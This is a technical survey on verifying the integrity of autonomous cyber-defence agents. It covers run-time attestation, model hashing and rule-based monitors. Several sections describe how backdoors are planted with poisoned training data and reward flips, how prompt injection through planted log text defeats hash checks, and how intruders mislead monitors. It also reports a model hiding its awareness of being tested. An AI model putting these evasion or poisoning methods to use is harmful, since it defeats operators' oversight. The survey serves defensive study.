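On a real quadcopter, 22 tasks took between 4 and 30 per cent longer, and the average time for each stayed within its limit. A task can stay within its limit on average and still occasionally miss a deadline. For the pump and the oxygen concentrator, where a late task could be dangerous, the researchers also analysed the worst case and found that the deadlines would still be met.

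ARI can detect hijacked control flow, critical variables outside their expected range, and attacks on timing. In one test, researchers simulated jamming three of every four GPS messages. A minor task then sometimes finished early, so navigation commands came at irregular intervals, which can destabilise a drone. Every instruction was genuine, but the recorded times revealed the disturbance. Recording the times added 7.4 per cent to the running time.

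However, the results come late. In the most demanding drone setting, an hour's flight produced a 0.65-gigabyte log, which a workstation took about ten minutes to check. At the same rates, a six-hour mission would produce almost four gigabytes, which would take an hour to check. Checking the log is useful for deciding afterwards whether to believe what a defence agent reported, but an intruder could have done the damage by then.

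### Checks that can act during the mission

Early designs also depended on the compromised device to send its own log. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* describes newer "auditing" designs that interrupt the program and send the log when storage fills up, a time limit passes or the program ends. A vehicle without a radio link could send the log to an onboard verifier.

Another approach lets the device contain damage by itself, without a verifier. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents PAIR, a hardware design for microcontrollers. If a task violates its run-time rules, the hardware prevents it from running again until someone updates it, while the other tasks continue. But an enemy who could repeatedly provoke violations might shut down the agent's tasks one by one, and a vehicle far from base would have nobody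 to update them.

The overhead of recording still limits what designers can check. *RunPBA* (2025) uses features already present in off-the-shelf microcontrollers, whereas many earlier designs needed custom hardware. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses the processor's hardware performance counters, which count events such as jumps. For larger ARM programs, *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) presents a design that keeps the log in a protected area inside the program's own process, so each entry adds little more overhead than an ordinary function call. The total overhead was greatest for a Python interpreter and the chess program Stockfish, which jump constantly, and small for numerical programs with few jumps. A planner that searches through possible responses resembles the chess program, so it would incur more overhead than a neural network, which mostly does arithmetic.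 The planner is also one of the parts most worth checking.

### Attacks that change only data

Control-flow attestation misses attacks that change a value without changing the program's path. The AICAproto21 prototype, for example, sends an attacker's traffic to a decoy machine. If an intruder replaced the decoy's address in memory with another, the program would execute the same instructions in the same order but send the traffic to the wrong place. Abera and colleagues placed such attacks outside the scope of C-FLAT. C-FLAT detected the altered dose only because the pump's program repeats a loop more often for a larger dose.

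In data-flow checking, developers work out in advance which instructions may write each value, and the program confirms, before using a value, that one of those instructions wrote it last. Checking every value is slow. *Opportunistic Data Flow Integrity for Real-time Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs checks in the time that real-time systems reserve for their slowest possible case but usually do not need. Across eight systems, the method checked on average 95.5 per cent of all memory operations and 99.3 per cent of those that affected safety-critical control. It added 2.7 per cent to the worst-case running time. An attacker may still be able to exploit the unchecked operations.

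*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system for the autopilots of robotic vehicles, combines the two kinds of check. The device checks segments of the path and records which ones it has approved, and a remote verifier later examines the path as a whole. ARTO also protects critical variables by checking both their values and where the program reads them from. In tests, it countered control-flow and data-only attacks while keeping running times within real-time limits. Of the recent designs, it comes closest to what an isolated vehicle needs, because the device does part of the checking at once and can leave the rest until it regains contact.

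Neither kind of check shows whether a value is true. If a forged alert arrives through the normal channel, the right instruction will write it to memory and the program will follow a permitted path. For machines that move, designers can compare what the machine did with what it was meant to do. *TAT* (2026) does this for industrial robotic arms by combining a record of motion commands with measurements of the joints. It adds at most 0.14 per cent to running time and 2.30 per cent to memory use. A defence agent rarely has an equivalent of the joint sensors, because it mostly changes software and an intruder in the kernel can falsify the agent's view of the result.

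### Monitors that read memory from outside

A monitor outside the operating system can examine the agent and the kernel without relying on either for information. It may run on a separate device with direct access to the computer's memory, or in a hypervisor, which has more privilege than the kernel. It hashes the kernel's and the agent's code in memory and compares the results with reference values. It can also compare the processes it finds in memory with the list the kernel gives to other programs. A process that appears in memory but not on the list suggests a rootkit is hiding it.

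An intruder in the kernel cannot simply switch such a monitor off, but may still be able to mislead it. On many computers the kernel controls which memory an attached device can reach, and an intruder may use this to show the device a clean copy. If the monitor reads memory at intervals, it can also miss short intrusions, with the same probabilities as before. Kernel updates can cause false alarms, because the monitor reads only raw bytes, and interpreting them depends on where each version of the kernel keeps its data.

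A hypervisor can better protect code that should never change by marking the memory that holds it as read-only. The processor then blocks any attempt to write there and alerts the hypervisor at once. This closes the gap for that code, provided that the hypervisor has no flaw the intruder can exploit. The hypervisor can also attest to what it finds. *HPCCFA* cites an earlier design in which a component on the hypervisor reports the run-time integrity of virtual machines to remote users, and a protected execution environment guards that component.

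Monitoring from inside the kernel is easier to install but gives weaker protection. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built AEGIS for AI agents on supercomputers. These agents may follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, even when their code is intact. AEGIS records an agent's requests to the Linux kernel and checks them every second against rules about which files, network addresses and tools the agent's task requires. It detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, with a median delay of less than a second, and raised no false alarms in the normal work they tested. In a separate comparison, the rules alone caught 75 per cent of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100 per cent.

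AEGIS assumes that the attacker does not start with administrator access and does not compromise the verifier. An AICA cannot rely on either assumption, because an intruder in its kernel could falsify the records at their source. The same rules would be more reliable if a hypervisor collected the evidence.

V2 Security's *you can’t trust what you don't verify* (2026), a notice for a May 2026 talk, still called run-time attestation "a fundamental open problem". That description is fair for a complete agent on a general-purpose computer, although results for autopilots and other small controllers are now good.

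### Run-time checks on the vehicle's agent

One requirement in the AICA architecture is already close to control-flow attestation. Kott and colleagues want the function that monitors the agent's actions to examine the path the software takes for a given input and compare it with prior knowledge of how the software legitimately behaves. They suggest testing logical statements that should always hold while the program runs. For the vehicle, one such statement would be that the agent never starts a deletion before action selection has approved it.

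On the navigation computer, designers could combine several checks. Protected code could measure the agent at unpredictable moments, about once a minute, and the onboard chip could collect the results. Control-flow and data-flow checks could cover action selection and action execution, which turn a plan into changes on the computer. A hypervisor could monitor the kernel. If the intruder overwrote the agent's code at hour two and left the change in place, the next measurement would record it about a minute later on average, and the chip would normally collect that result within another minute.

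These checks would cover the agent's parts unevenly.

| Part | What run-time checks can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Any change still present at the next measurement; a hypervisor can block changes at once | Changes that the intruder reverses between measurements, if no hypervisor guards the code |
| Learned model | Altered weights, if the model should stay fixed during the mission | Harmful changes that arrive through the agent's own learning |
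| Knowledge base and goals | Changes to a copy in memory that should stay fixed | False entries that arrive through an approved channel |
| Working memory | Values that the wrong instruction wrote; values that send the program down a forbidden path | False values that the right instruction wrote |
| Sensor inputs | Tampering with the agent's code for reading them | False readings and forged log entries |
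| Effectors | Tampering with the tools, if designers check those programs too | False status reports from tools that nobody checks |
| Keys | Replacement of a key | Copying of a key |

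## Checking learned models, knowledge and instructions

A run-time check can use a hash to show that the agent's model still has the weights its operators approved. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an observation into a decision. A matching hash doesn't show that the weights are sound. For ordinary code it is fairly strong evidence of soundness, because someone could have read the code before approving it, but nobody can read a learned model in that way.

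### What a model's hash covers

A reviewer of a program that deletes files can find the instruction that deletes them and the condition that triggers it. A model with eight billion weights has no such instruction, and its tendency to delete a file may depend on millions of weights that also affect other decisions. The people who approve the model have to rely on tests and on what they know about its training data. The hash will later match as long as the model is the one they approved, even if they were wrong to approve it.

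The hash also has to cover everything that shapes the model's output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) retrains a large model with less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small set of new ones. For a layer with a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 adds two narrow tables with 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. The program adds the product of these two tables to the original table. An intruder who loaded such an adapter could change the model's behaviour while the main file still matched its hash. The approved list therefore has to name every file the agent may load, and the loading program has to reject all others.

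Developers often compress a model's weights so that it fits on a small computer, which changes the hash and slightly alters the model's behaviour. The operators should test and approve the compressed version, since that is the one the vehicle will run.

If the model runs on another machine, the agent has no file to hash. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying AI agents, describes SVIP, a method for attesting that a particular model produced a particular output. This would reveal a substituted model but not a flaw in the approved one.

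### Backdoors from poisoned training data

A backdoored model is the clearest example of an unsound model with a correct hash. An attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that link a trigger to the behaviour the attacker wants. The developers then train the model, test it without the trigger, find nothing wrong and record its hash.

The attacker may need very little poisoned data. Earlier research cited in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on. The paper itself showed that clean data can make the poison work.

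Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small language model with public weights. It had four steps:

1. The researchers instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German. They gave it requests to continue a list of numbers, each from a user called Michael, and collected 5,000 replies. The replies contained only numbers.
2. An uninstructed copy answered similar requests from users with other names or no name. These replies were the clean data.
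3. The researchers trained fresh copies of the model on the 5,000 poisoned examples, alone or mixed with clean ones.
4. They asked each trained copy ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

The copy trained only on poisoned data never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, 72 per cent of the answers to Michael were in German, while answers to everyone else stayed in English. Longer training on the same poisoned data had no effect, and twenty times as much poisoned data without clean data produced at most 4 per cent German answers. When the researchers removed the names from the training data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings.

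The effect also appeared where the training data was less peculiar than number lists.

| Experiment | Trigger | Behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tests, Qwen3-8B | An instruction to care only about passing | Harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
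| Handwritten digits, small image classifier | A white patch in the corner | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the result as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training could link German to either. It links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the link never shows because nobody sets that task in conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

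L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated data, for which q = 0, leaves it at 3 per cent.

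The formula fits the general pattern, including the finding that replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the German answers. It doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The evidence is also narrow because, apart from the image classifier, the researchers retrained only two small language models, nearly always with LoRA, on poison they had built themselves.

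Still, the finding suggests that testing each dataset separately is not enough to approve training data for a defence agent. Suppose a contractor supplies incident records in which a certain computer name always appears. The developers train a test model on only those records, find no harm, and merge them with the operators' own records in the same format. The merged data could then produce a backdoor that neither set would have produced alone. Developers should test the model trained on the full mixture, although testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to include it in their known-answer tests. Clarke and colleagues propose removing features that identify a record's source, such as unusual templates, before mixing, but have not tested this.

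### Poisoned rewards and false observations

Many experimental cyber-defence agents learn by reinforcement from records of their observations, actions and rewards. An attacker who can edit those records can change how the agent acts in one chosen situation.

Suppose that, when a particular warning appears, isolating the computer earns an average of 10 points and waiting earns 8. The attacker reverses the sign of the reward in a fraction f of the isolation records for that warning. Their average becomes

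10(1 − f) − 10f = 10(1 − 2f).

The agent learns to wait once this falls below 8, which happens when f exceeds 10 per cent. If those isolation records are one in a thousand training records, the attacker needs to alter only slightly more than one in ten thousand of the total. The agent would still respond normally to every other warning, and its overall score would hardly change.

This calculation treats each situation separately, but what a neural network learns in one situation affects what it does in others. The altered records might therefore have a weaker or wider effect on a network. Clarke and colleagues experimented with an image classifier that, like many reinforcement-learning agents, is a small network trained for one task. It learned to misread patched digits of kinds that had never carried the patch in training.

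An attacker can also deceive the agent without tampering with its training, by feeding it a false observation such as the forged alert that blames the navigation program for an attack. The agent then has the approved weights and calculates correctly, and stopping the program would be reasonable if the alert were true.

An enemy with a copy of the model, which a captured vehicle would supply, can do this much more efficiently. Where the agent's scores for two actions are nearly equal, a slight change in the input may reverse their order, and the enemy can search offline for the smallest change that does so. Hashing the weights does not protect against this, and the same forged input could work on every vehicle that carries the same approved model. The operators could require evidence from a second source, such as network traffic monitored by the radio computer, before the agent takes a drastic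 action. That helps if the intruder controls only one of the two computers.

### Agents that learn during a mission

The three options for learning in the AICA architecture need different checks. Fixed hashes are enough to check an agent that learns nothing during a mission, but an enemy who finds a weakness in such an agent can exploit it until the vehicle returns.

An agent that learns only to write reports has to keep its new records separate from the component that selects actions, both on disk and in the program. If the planner reads those records, they can influence the agent's actions, and the fixed hash no longer covers everything that affects those actions. Data-flow checks could confirm that no value from the records reaches action selection.

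An agent that changes its own goals and policies in the field has no fixed reference value to check them against. Designers have three substitutes, which work better together.

**A signed chain of changes.** The agent starts from an approved model with weights w₀. Each time the agent learns, a protected component records the hashes of the old weights, the new weights and the data used, along with the authority for the change. It adds each record to a hash chain, as a TPM adds measurements to a register, and signs the result. A verifier can follow the chain from w₀ to the current weights. *AI Identity* describes AuditableLLM, a system that keeps a similar hash chain of every update to a language model, including updates that make the model forget something.

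A chain of this kind has two weak points, which *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports in its own chained log of agents' actions. The software detects an altered entry or a deletion from the middle, but not the removal of the latest entries, because nothing records how long the chain should be. An attacker with the signing key can also write a different history that passes every check. On the vehicle, a TPM counter that only increases could record the length. The onboard verifier chip could hold the signing key, but it would have to sign only changes that met the operators' rules, because an intruder could get any change approved if the chip signed whatever the agent sent.

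Even a perfect chain does not show that the agent learned from genuine events, since an intruder may have staged them. The operators could later repeat the training from the stored data and compare the resulting hash with the recorded one. This would expose weights that did not come from those data, but only if training gives exactly the same result each time. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding, so designers would have to plan for repeatability from the start.

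**Limits on what may change.** The agent might limit the size of a change by rejecting new weights w whose distance from the originals, ‖w − w₀‖, exceeds some value, or by allowing learning only in a small adapter. The evidence suggests that this is weak protection. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to teach the German backdoor.

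Limits on actions are easier to defend. The operators could require that, after every change to the agent, its rules permit only actions from the set they originally approved. The agent could then learn to prefer one approved response to another, but could not give itself permission to stop the navigation program while the vehicle is moving. An intruder could still teach it to permit too little. For example, an agent that has learned never to block anything would stay within the approved set but provide no defence, so the operators also need a list of responses that learning may not remove. The component that enforces both requirements has to be separate from the part that learns.

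**Comparison with a frozen copy.** The vehicle can carry the model it left with and run it beside the one that has learned. For N observations, the disagreement rate is

d = (number of observations on which the two choose different actions) / N.

Learning is meant to change some of the agent's decisions, so a high rate of disagreement with the frozen copy does not prove tampering. The comparison is more useful for individual decisions. Suppose an intruder teaches the agent a backdoor at hour three. The two copies may agree on everything until the trigger arrives, and then the frozen copy, which never learned the backdoor, will probably choose differently. A rule that the agent may delete nothing unless both copies agree would catch the backdoor the first time it tried to delete something, but would sometimes block a genuine improvement.

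The agent must always compare its current model with a frozen copy of the one that left base. If it instead compares each version with the one before and accepts up to 5 per cent disagreement, ten changes of 4 per cent each could add up to 40 per cent without raising an alarm. Comparison with the frozen copy can still miss a backdoor that was already in the model at departure, because the copy has it too, and can miss forged observations, because both models receive them.

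### Knowledge and rules

A knowledge base mixes entries that should stay fixed with entries that the agent adds, so hashing the whole file would raise an alarm at every addition. It is better to keep the operators' entries in one store and the agent's in another, and to record where each new entry came from.

For the fixed store, designers can use a hash tree. They hash every entry, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one value remains, which the operators sign. To check one entry among a million, the agent needs only that entry and about 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. It can therefore check each entry as it uses it, without reading the rest. If an intruder had raised one of the rewards recorded in MASCARA's knowledge base, this check would reveal the change.

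Entries the agent has learned itself cannot be checked against a value signed in advance, so the planner can treat them with more caution. For example, it could use a learned entry to flag a program as suspicious, but require a loaded entry or a second source before deleting anything. Entries from other agents need the same caution, because a valid signature identifies the sender but does not show that the contents are true.

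Rules that the agent rewrites are easier to examine than weights because a small, separate program can read them. The program can reject a rule that names a forbidden action or removes a protection, but it cannot determine whether the agent had good evidence for the rule.

### Agents that take instructions as text

An agent built on a large language model receives many of its instructions as ordinary text. The developer writes a system prompt describing the agent's role and limits, and the software places it before the model's other input. Editing one sentence of this prompt can change the agent's behaviour as much as replacing a component changes an ordinary program. The prompt is short and seldom changes, so a hash is a good way to check that it has not been altered.

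Nguyen and Husain built Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), released in 2026, to check such agents when they work across organisations. Before an agent's model runs, ATI makes three comparisons:

- the running model with the approved model;
- a listed tool, which in the tests was web search, with the approved one, identified by its module and function names;
- the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with the approved hash.

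In the released package, the calling agent's host reports what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares this with an approved record in the agent's identity token. If any comparison fails, ATI refuses the request. Other parts of the system verify the sender's key and certificate, apply rules to each tool use, and keep the signed log.

Nguyen and Husain tested 14 kinds of attack in a simulated federation of organisations with student records. They planned 75 trials of each attack, using five language models, five wordings and three repeats. A panel of five models judged whether ATI or the agent had stopped the attack. Four of the attacks show what the three comparisons can do.

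| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with the comparisons in place |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides an instruction in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

Without ATI, a trial could end safely only if the agent's own model refused the harmful request. In the model-replacement trials, the substituted model never refused and carried on with the task. The comparisons removed this dependence on the model with little overhead. All the checks for a typical request took about 174 microseconds, and legitimate tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time with ATI and 91 per cent without it.

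Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their test version can detect changes made by ordinary software but not by an adversary who controls the host, because it runs in the same process as the agent and relies on measurements that the host reports. It has no hardware root of trust and does not measure the program files, the container or the operating system. It checks an agent only where a request first enters the federation, and does not repeat the check on agents that the request reaches later.

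For an AICA, the most serious limit is the assumption that the host is trustworthy. The monitor is only about 350 lines of Python, so it is a good candidate for the small protected checker that Anderson's requirements call for, if designers moved it out of the agent's process and onto protected hardware. Identifying a tool by name is also weaker than hashing it, because an intruder can edit a function without changing its name.

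### Why planted text passes

The last row of the table shows a different kind of limit, one that better hardware would not remove. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in data that the agent will read. In the ATI tests, a student adviser's notes contained an instruction to output text chosen by the attacker. The model, the tool and the system prompt were all exactly as approved. The share of attacks stopped depended on the agent's model, ranging from none on two models to 93 per cent on another.

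The comparisons fail because a language model processes the system prompt and the data as one sequence of text. The software can mark the boundary between them, and training can teach the model to follow only the system prompt, but nothing in the model's calculation prevents it from following instructions in the data. The hash covers the system prompt, which should stay the same, but it cannot cover the data because an agent that accepted only log entries approved in advance would learn nothing about an attack.

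A defence agent is unusually exposed to planted text because its work is largely reading data that attackers' actions have generated. A web server records the addresses that visitors request, and a login service may record the user names they try. An attacker who has not yet broken in can type a sentence into either, and the system will write it to the log. The sentence might state that the navigation program is malicious and that the operators want it stopped. Every integrity check on the log would pass, because the log accurately records what the attacker typed. An attacker could also plant such a sentence in messages from other agents.

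Filtering suspicious sentences helps somewhat, but an attacker can rephrase them. Limiting what the agent can do in response to the text is more dependable. In another ATI test, one organisation's agent asked another's to change its own records. A rule against such writes, applied when the agent called the database tool, raised the share of attacks stopped from 16 to 71 per cent. The rule did not stop every attack because it applied only to calls to that tool.

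Taint tracking generalises this idea. The system labels data by origin and passes the label to everything computed from that data. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) recommends tracking a model's output this way, with a policy that lists in advance the parts of the system the output must never influence. For the vehicle, these would include the goals file, the reference values and the verifier chip's settings. Designers could also label text from logs, and require confirmation from a source the attacker cannot write to before the agent deletes anything on the basis of that text. They could not forbid all actions that depend on such text, because nearly everything a defence agent does begins with a log entry or an alert.

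### Can a model detect that it has been altered?

A language model can answer questions about itself, so one possible check is to ask the agent whether anything has changed. Since 2025, researchers have tested a simple version of this. They alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and ask whether it detects anything unusual.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss bread and subtracted the average for other words. In a different conversation, Lindsey told the model that such patterns could be injected, added this one to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injection. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported the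 injection before the word had appeared in the output, and named the concept.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. But success depended on the warning. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection.

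*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on open models with 500 concepts and traced how the answer arises. In Gemma3-27B, some internal features respond to the injected pattern and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model lacked this circuit and reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, with some false alarms.

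Bayes' rule shows how useful these rates would be to an operator. The last column below starts from a 10 per cent probability that someone has altered the model and counts every failure to detect an injection as a "no".

| Model | Injections detected | False alarms | Probability of alteration after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 of 100 | 8.2% |
| Gemma3-27B, as released | 10.8% | 0% | 9.0% |
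| Gemma3-27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma3-27B, before post-training | About 40% | 42.3% | 10.4% |

A "no" from the released models is almost no evidence, and a "yes" is stronger evidence, although 100 trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate, a "yes" from Opus 4.1 would raise the probability from 10 to 43 per cent. Newer models may do better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that adding and training one small set of numbers improved detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without increasing false alarms.

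Results are less encouraging for small models, which a vehicle is more likely to carry. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked a model about injected thoughts and also asked it factual questions whose correct answer was "no". Across 40 settings, injection pushed the model towards "yes" almost equally on both, so the apparent detection was only a bias towards agreement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoided this bias by asking three small models which of ten positions in a text contained the injection. All three beat the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but they did worse than chance when random patterns of the same strength replaced the concepts.

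That last finding matters because an intruder has no reason to inject a clear concept. Lindsey also found random patterns harder to detect. Opus 4.1 reported them in 9 of 100 trials, and only at much higher strengths than concepts required.

An intruder or a poisoned data set would alter the model's weights, which none of these experiments did. An injection disturbs an otherwise unchanged model, whereas new weights change the part that would have to detect the change. The large effect of removing refusal also shows how easily an edit can shift the model's answer, and an intruder could presumably shift it towards "no". In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model disowned it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. An intruder with that much access could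 make an agent vouch for an action it had not chosen.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A separate tool can examine the activations without questioning the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into such tools. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their output and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

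One such tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into sentences. It consists of two models trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must have carried. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. On a benchmark using a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

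This could help the people who approve a defence agent's model, because it gives them evidence about the weights beyond what a hash provides. It is less useful for finding a backdoor whose trigger they don't know, since the activations that reveal the behaviour may not occur until the trigger does. Once the agent is deployed, the tool could examine the model when a planted sentence or a trigger took effect. But the describing model starts as a copy of the model it examines, so running both would take roughly twice the memory. An intruder in the kernel could also replace the activations the tool reads with false ones.

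Mickens argues that security based on a model's self-reports, or on probes for features defined in words, can never be completely sound, because a model computes with numbers and translating them into language may lose information. The model that produces the description is also learned, so someone has to approve its weights, and a hash of those weights leaves the same doubt about whether they are sound.

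## Checking whether the agent behaves as intended

A learned model can affect a computer only through the agent's actions, so a separate program, called a monitor, can check those actions against written rules without interpreting the model's weights. Since no written specification captures everything the designers and operators intend, they have to choose the most important parts and state them precisely.

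### From an intention to a rule

Suppose that an AICA runs on a drone and that its operators want it to fight malware without bringing the drone down. One rule that follows from this is "never isolate a flight-control computer while airborne". Monitors usually take their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. In LTL the rule is

□(airborne → ¬isolate),

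where □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Two more symbols are useful. ◇p means that p happens eventually, and p U q means that q happens eventually and p holds at every moment until then.

LTL describes behaviour that goes on for ever, but a monitor has only the log so far. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains, that log is the beginning of a longer behaviour and not a complete one. The monitor therefore needs three verdicts, which *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines by what could still happen:

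- satisfied, if the rule will hold however the log continues;
- violated, if the rule will fail however the log continues;
- undecided, if the outcome depends on what comes next.

The table shows these verdicts for a short log and three rules. Rule 1 is the one above. Rule 2, ¬isolate U checked, forbids isolating a flight-control computer until the start-up check has passed. Rule 3, □(delete → ◇report), requires the agent to eventually report every deletion.

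| Step | Log entry | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the ground: the agent starts | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | On the ground: the start-up check passes | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 3 | Airborne: the agent deletes a suspicious file | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 4 | Airborne: the agent reports the deletion | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided |
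| 5 | Airborne: the agent isolates a flight-control computer | Violated | Satisfied | Undecided |

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, so reconnecting the computer at step 6 would not change the verdict on Rule 1. Before step 5, the best verdict that rule could receive was "undecided", because the agent could still break it at any time. For a "never" rule, "undecided" means "no violation so far".

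Rule 3 always stays undecided because after step 3 the report may still come, and after step 4 the agent may delete another file and never report it. A monitor for this rule would therefore never raise an alarm. With a deadline, it could. If the agent must report each deletion within ten seconds, the monitor can raise an alarm once ten seconds pass without a report.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* also discusses formula progression, a popular way to evaluate such rules one step at a time. After each log entry, the monitor rewrites the rule as a condition on the rest of the log. At step 3, Rule 3 becomes "report this deletion eventually, and keep following Rule 3", and at step 4 the first part disappears. Rule 2 becomes "true" at step 2, and Rule 1 becomes "false" at step 5. For rules like these, the monitor needs to store only the rewritten rule, not the whole log, so it can be small enough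 to come close to Anderson's requirements for a trustworthy checker.

Exact verdicts can take a long time to compute for complicated rules. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) describes a faster method for some rules, but it cannot recognise rules that are always true or impossible to satisfy. An impossible rule could easily arise if designers and operators separately wrote rules that contradicted each other. The exact method would return "violated" for such a rule before the agent had done anything. Operators could run the exact method at base, where they have time, and use the faster one in flight.

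A monitor that reads the log after the agent has acted can only report violations. To prevent them, it has to receive each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and block any action that would change a verdict to "violated".

### AICA's own monitoring

Action execution in the AICA architecture includes three functions for checking the agent's actions. Execution monitoring checks whether each action in the plan ran correctly. Effects monitoring examines what the action changed, including data, access permissions and the integrity of the parts it was meant to affect, and judges the result satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Execution adjustment compares the plan with both kinds of feedback. If it finds a problem, it changes how the agent carries out the plan or sends the plan back for revision. If it cannot adjust, the agent contacts other agents, a command centre or a human operator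 to agree on a new plan. Kott and colleagues leave the question of how to update a plan while it is running to later research.

An example in their chapter on learning shows why the agent needs to check the effects of its actions as well as whether they were carried out. An agent finds an unexpected file, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. It then observes traffic to or from the enemy's command system, which shows that the intruder is still there.

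These functions compare the agent's actions with its plan, so they cannot detect a bad plan, such as one that follows an edited goals file. A rule that does not come from the plan, such as Rule 1, can catch some bad plans.

All three functions also depend on sensors whose readings the attacker may have falsified. Kott and colleagues suggest that both kinds of monitoring could use the agent's ordinary sensing, and execution adjustment relies on the results of that monitoring. An intruder can also stop the agent from watching something by deleting it from the list of things to watch, which the agent keeps in working memory.

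Rule monitors have the same weakness. If an intruder makes the altitude sensor report that the drone is on the ground, "airborne" is false and Rule 1 allows the isolation. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) deals with an easier case, in which the monitor can observe only part of what happens. It adds three verdicts: the rule will remain undefined; the outcome is unknown but the monitor will never detect a violation; and the outcome is unknown but the monitor will never observe the rule being satisfied. These would help if the altitude sensor failed, because the monitor would not have to treat a missing reading as "on the ground", but they would not help against a false reading that looks normal. A stricter rule could allow the isolation only if two independent sources, such as a switch in the landing gear and the satellite position, both show that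 the drone is parked, so that an intruder would have to falsify both.

### Known-answer tests

A monitor checks only the actions that the agent takes. In a known-answer test, by contrast, designers give a component an input whose correct output they already know. The established model for these tests comes from cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts, signs and hashes data. NIST, the US standards agency, sets the requirements for these modules in FIPS 140-3, which refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 for the details.

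For example, a module can test its SHA-256 function by hashing the letters "abc" and comparing the result with the correct value, which begins ba7816bf. The main self-tests, as atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) describes them, come at two stages:

1. At start-up, the module checks the integrity of its own software. At the two highest of the four security levels, it must do this with a digital signature.
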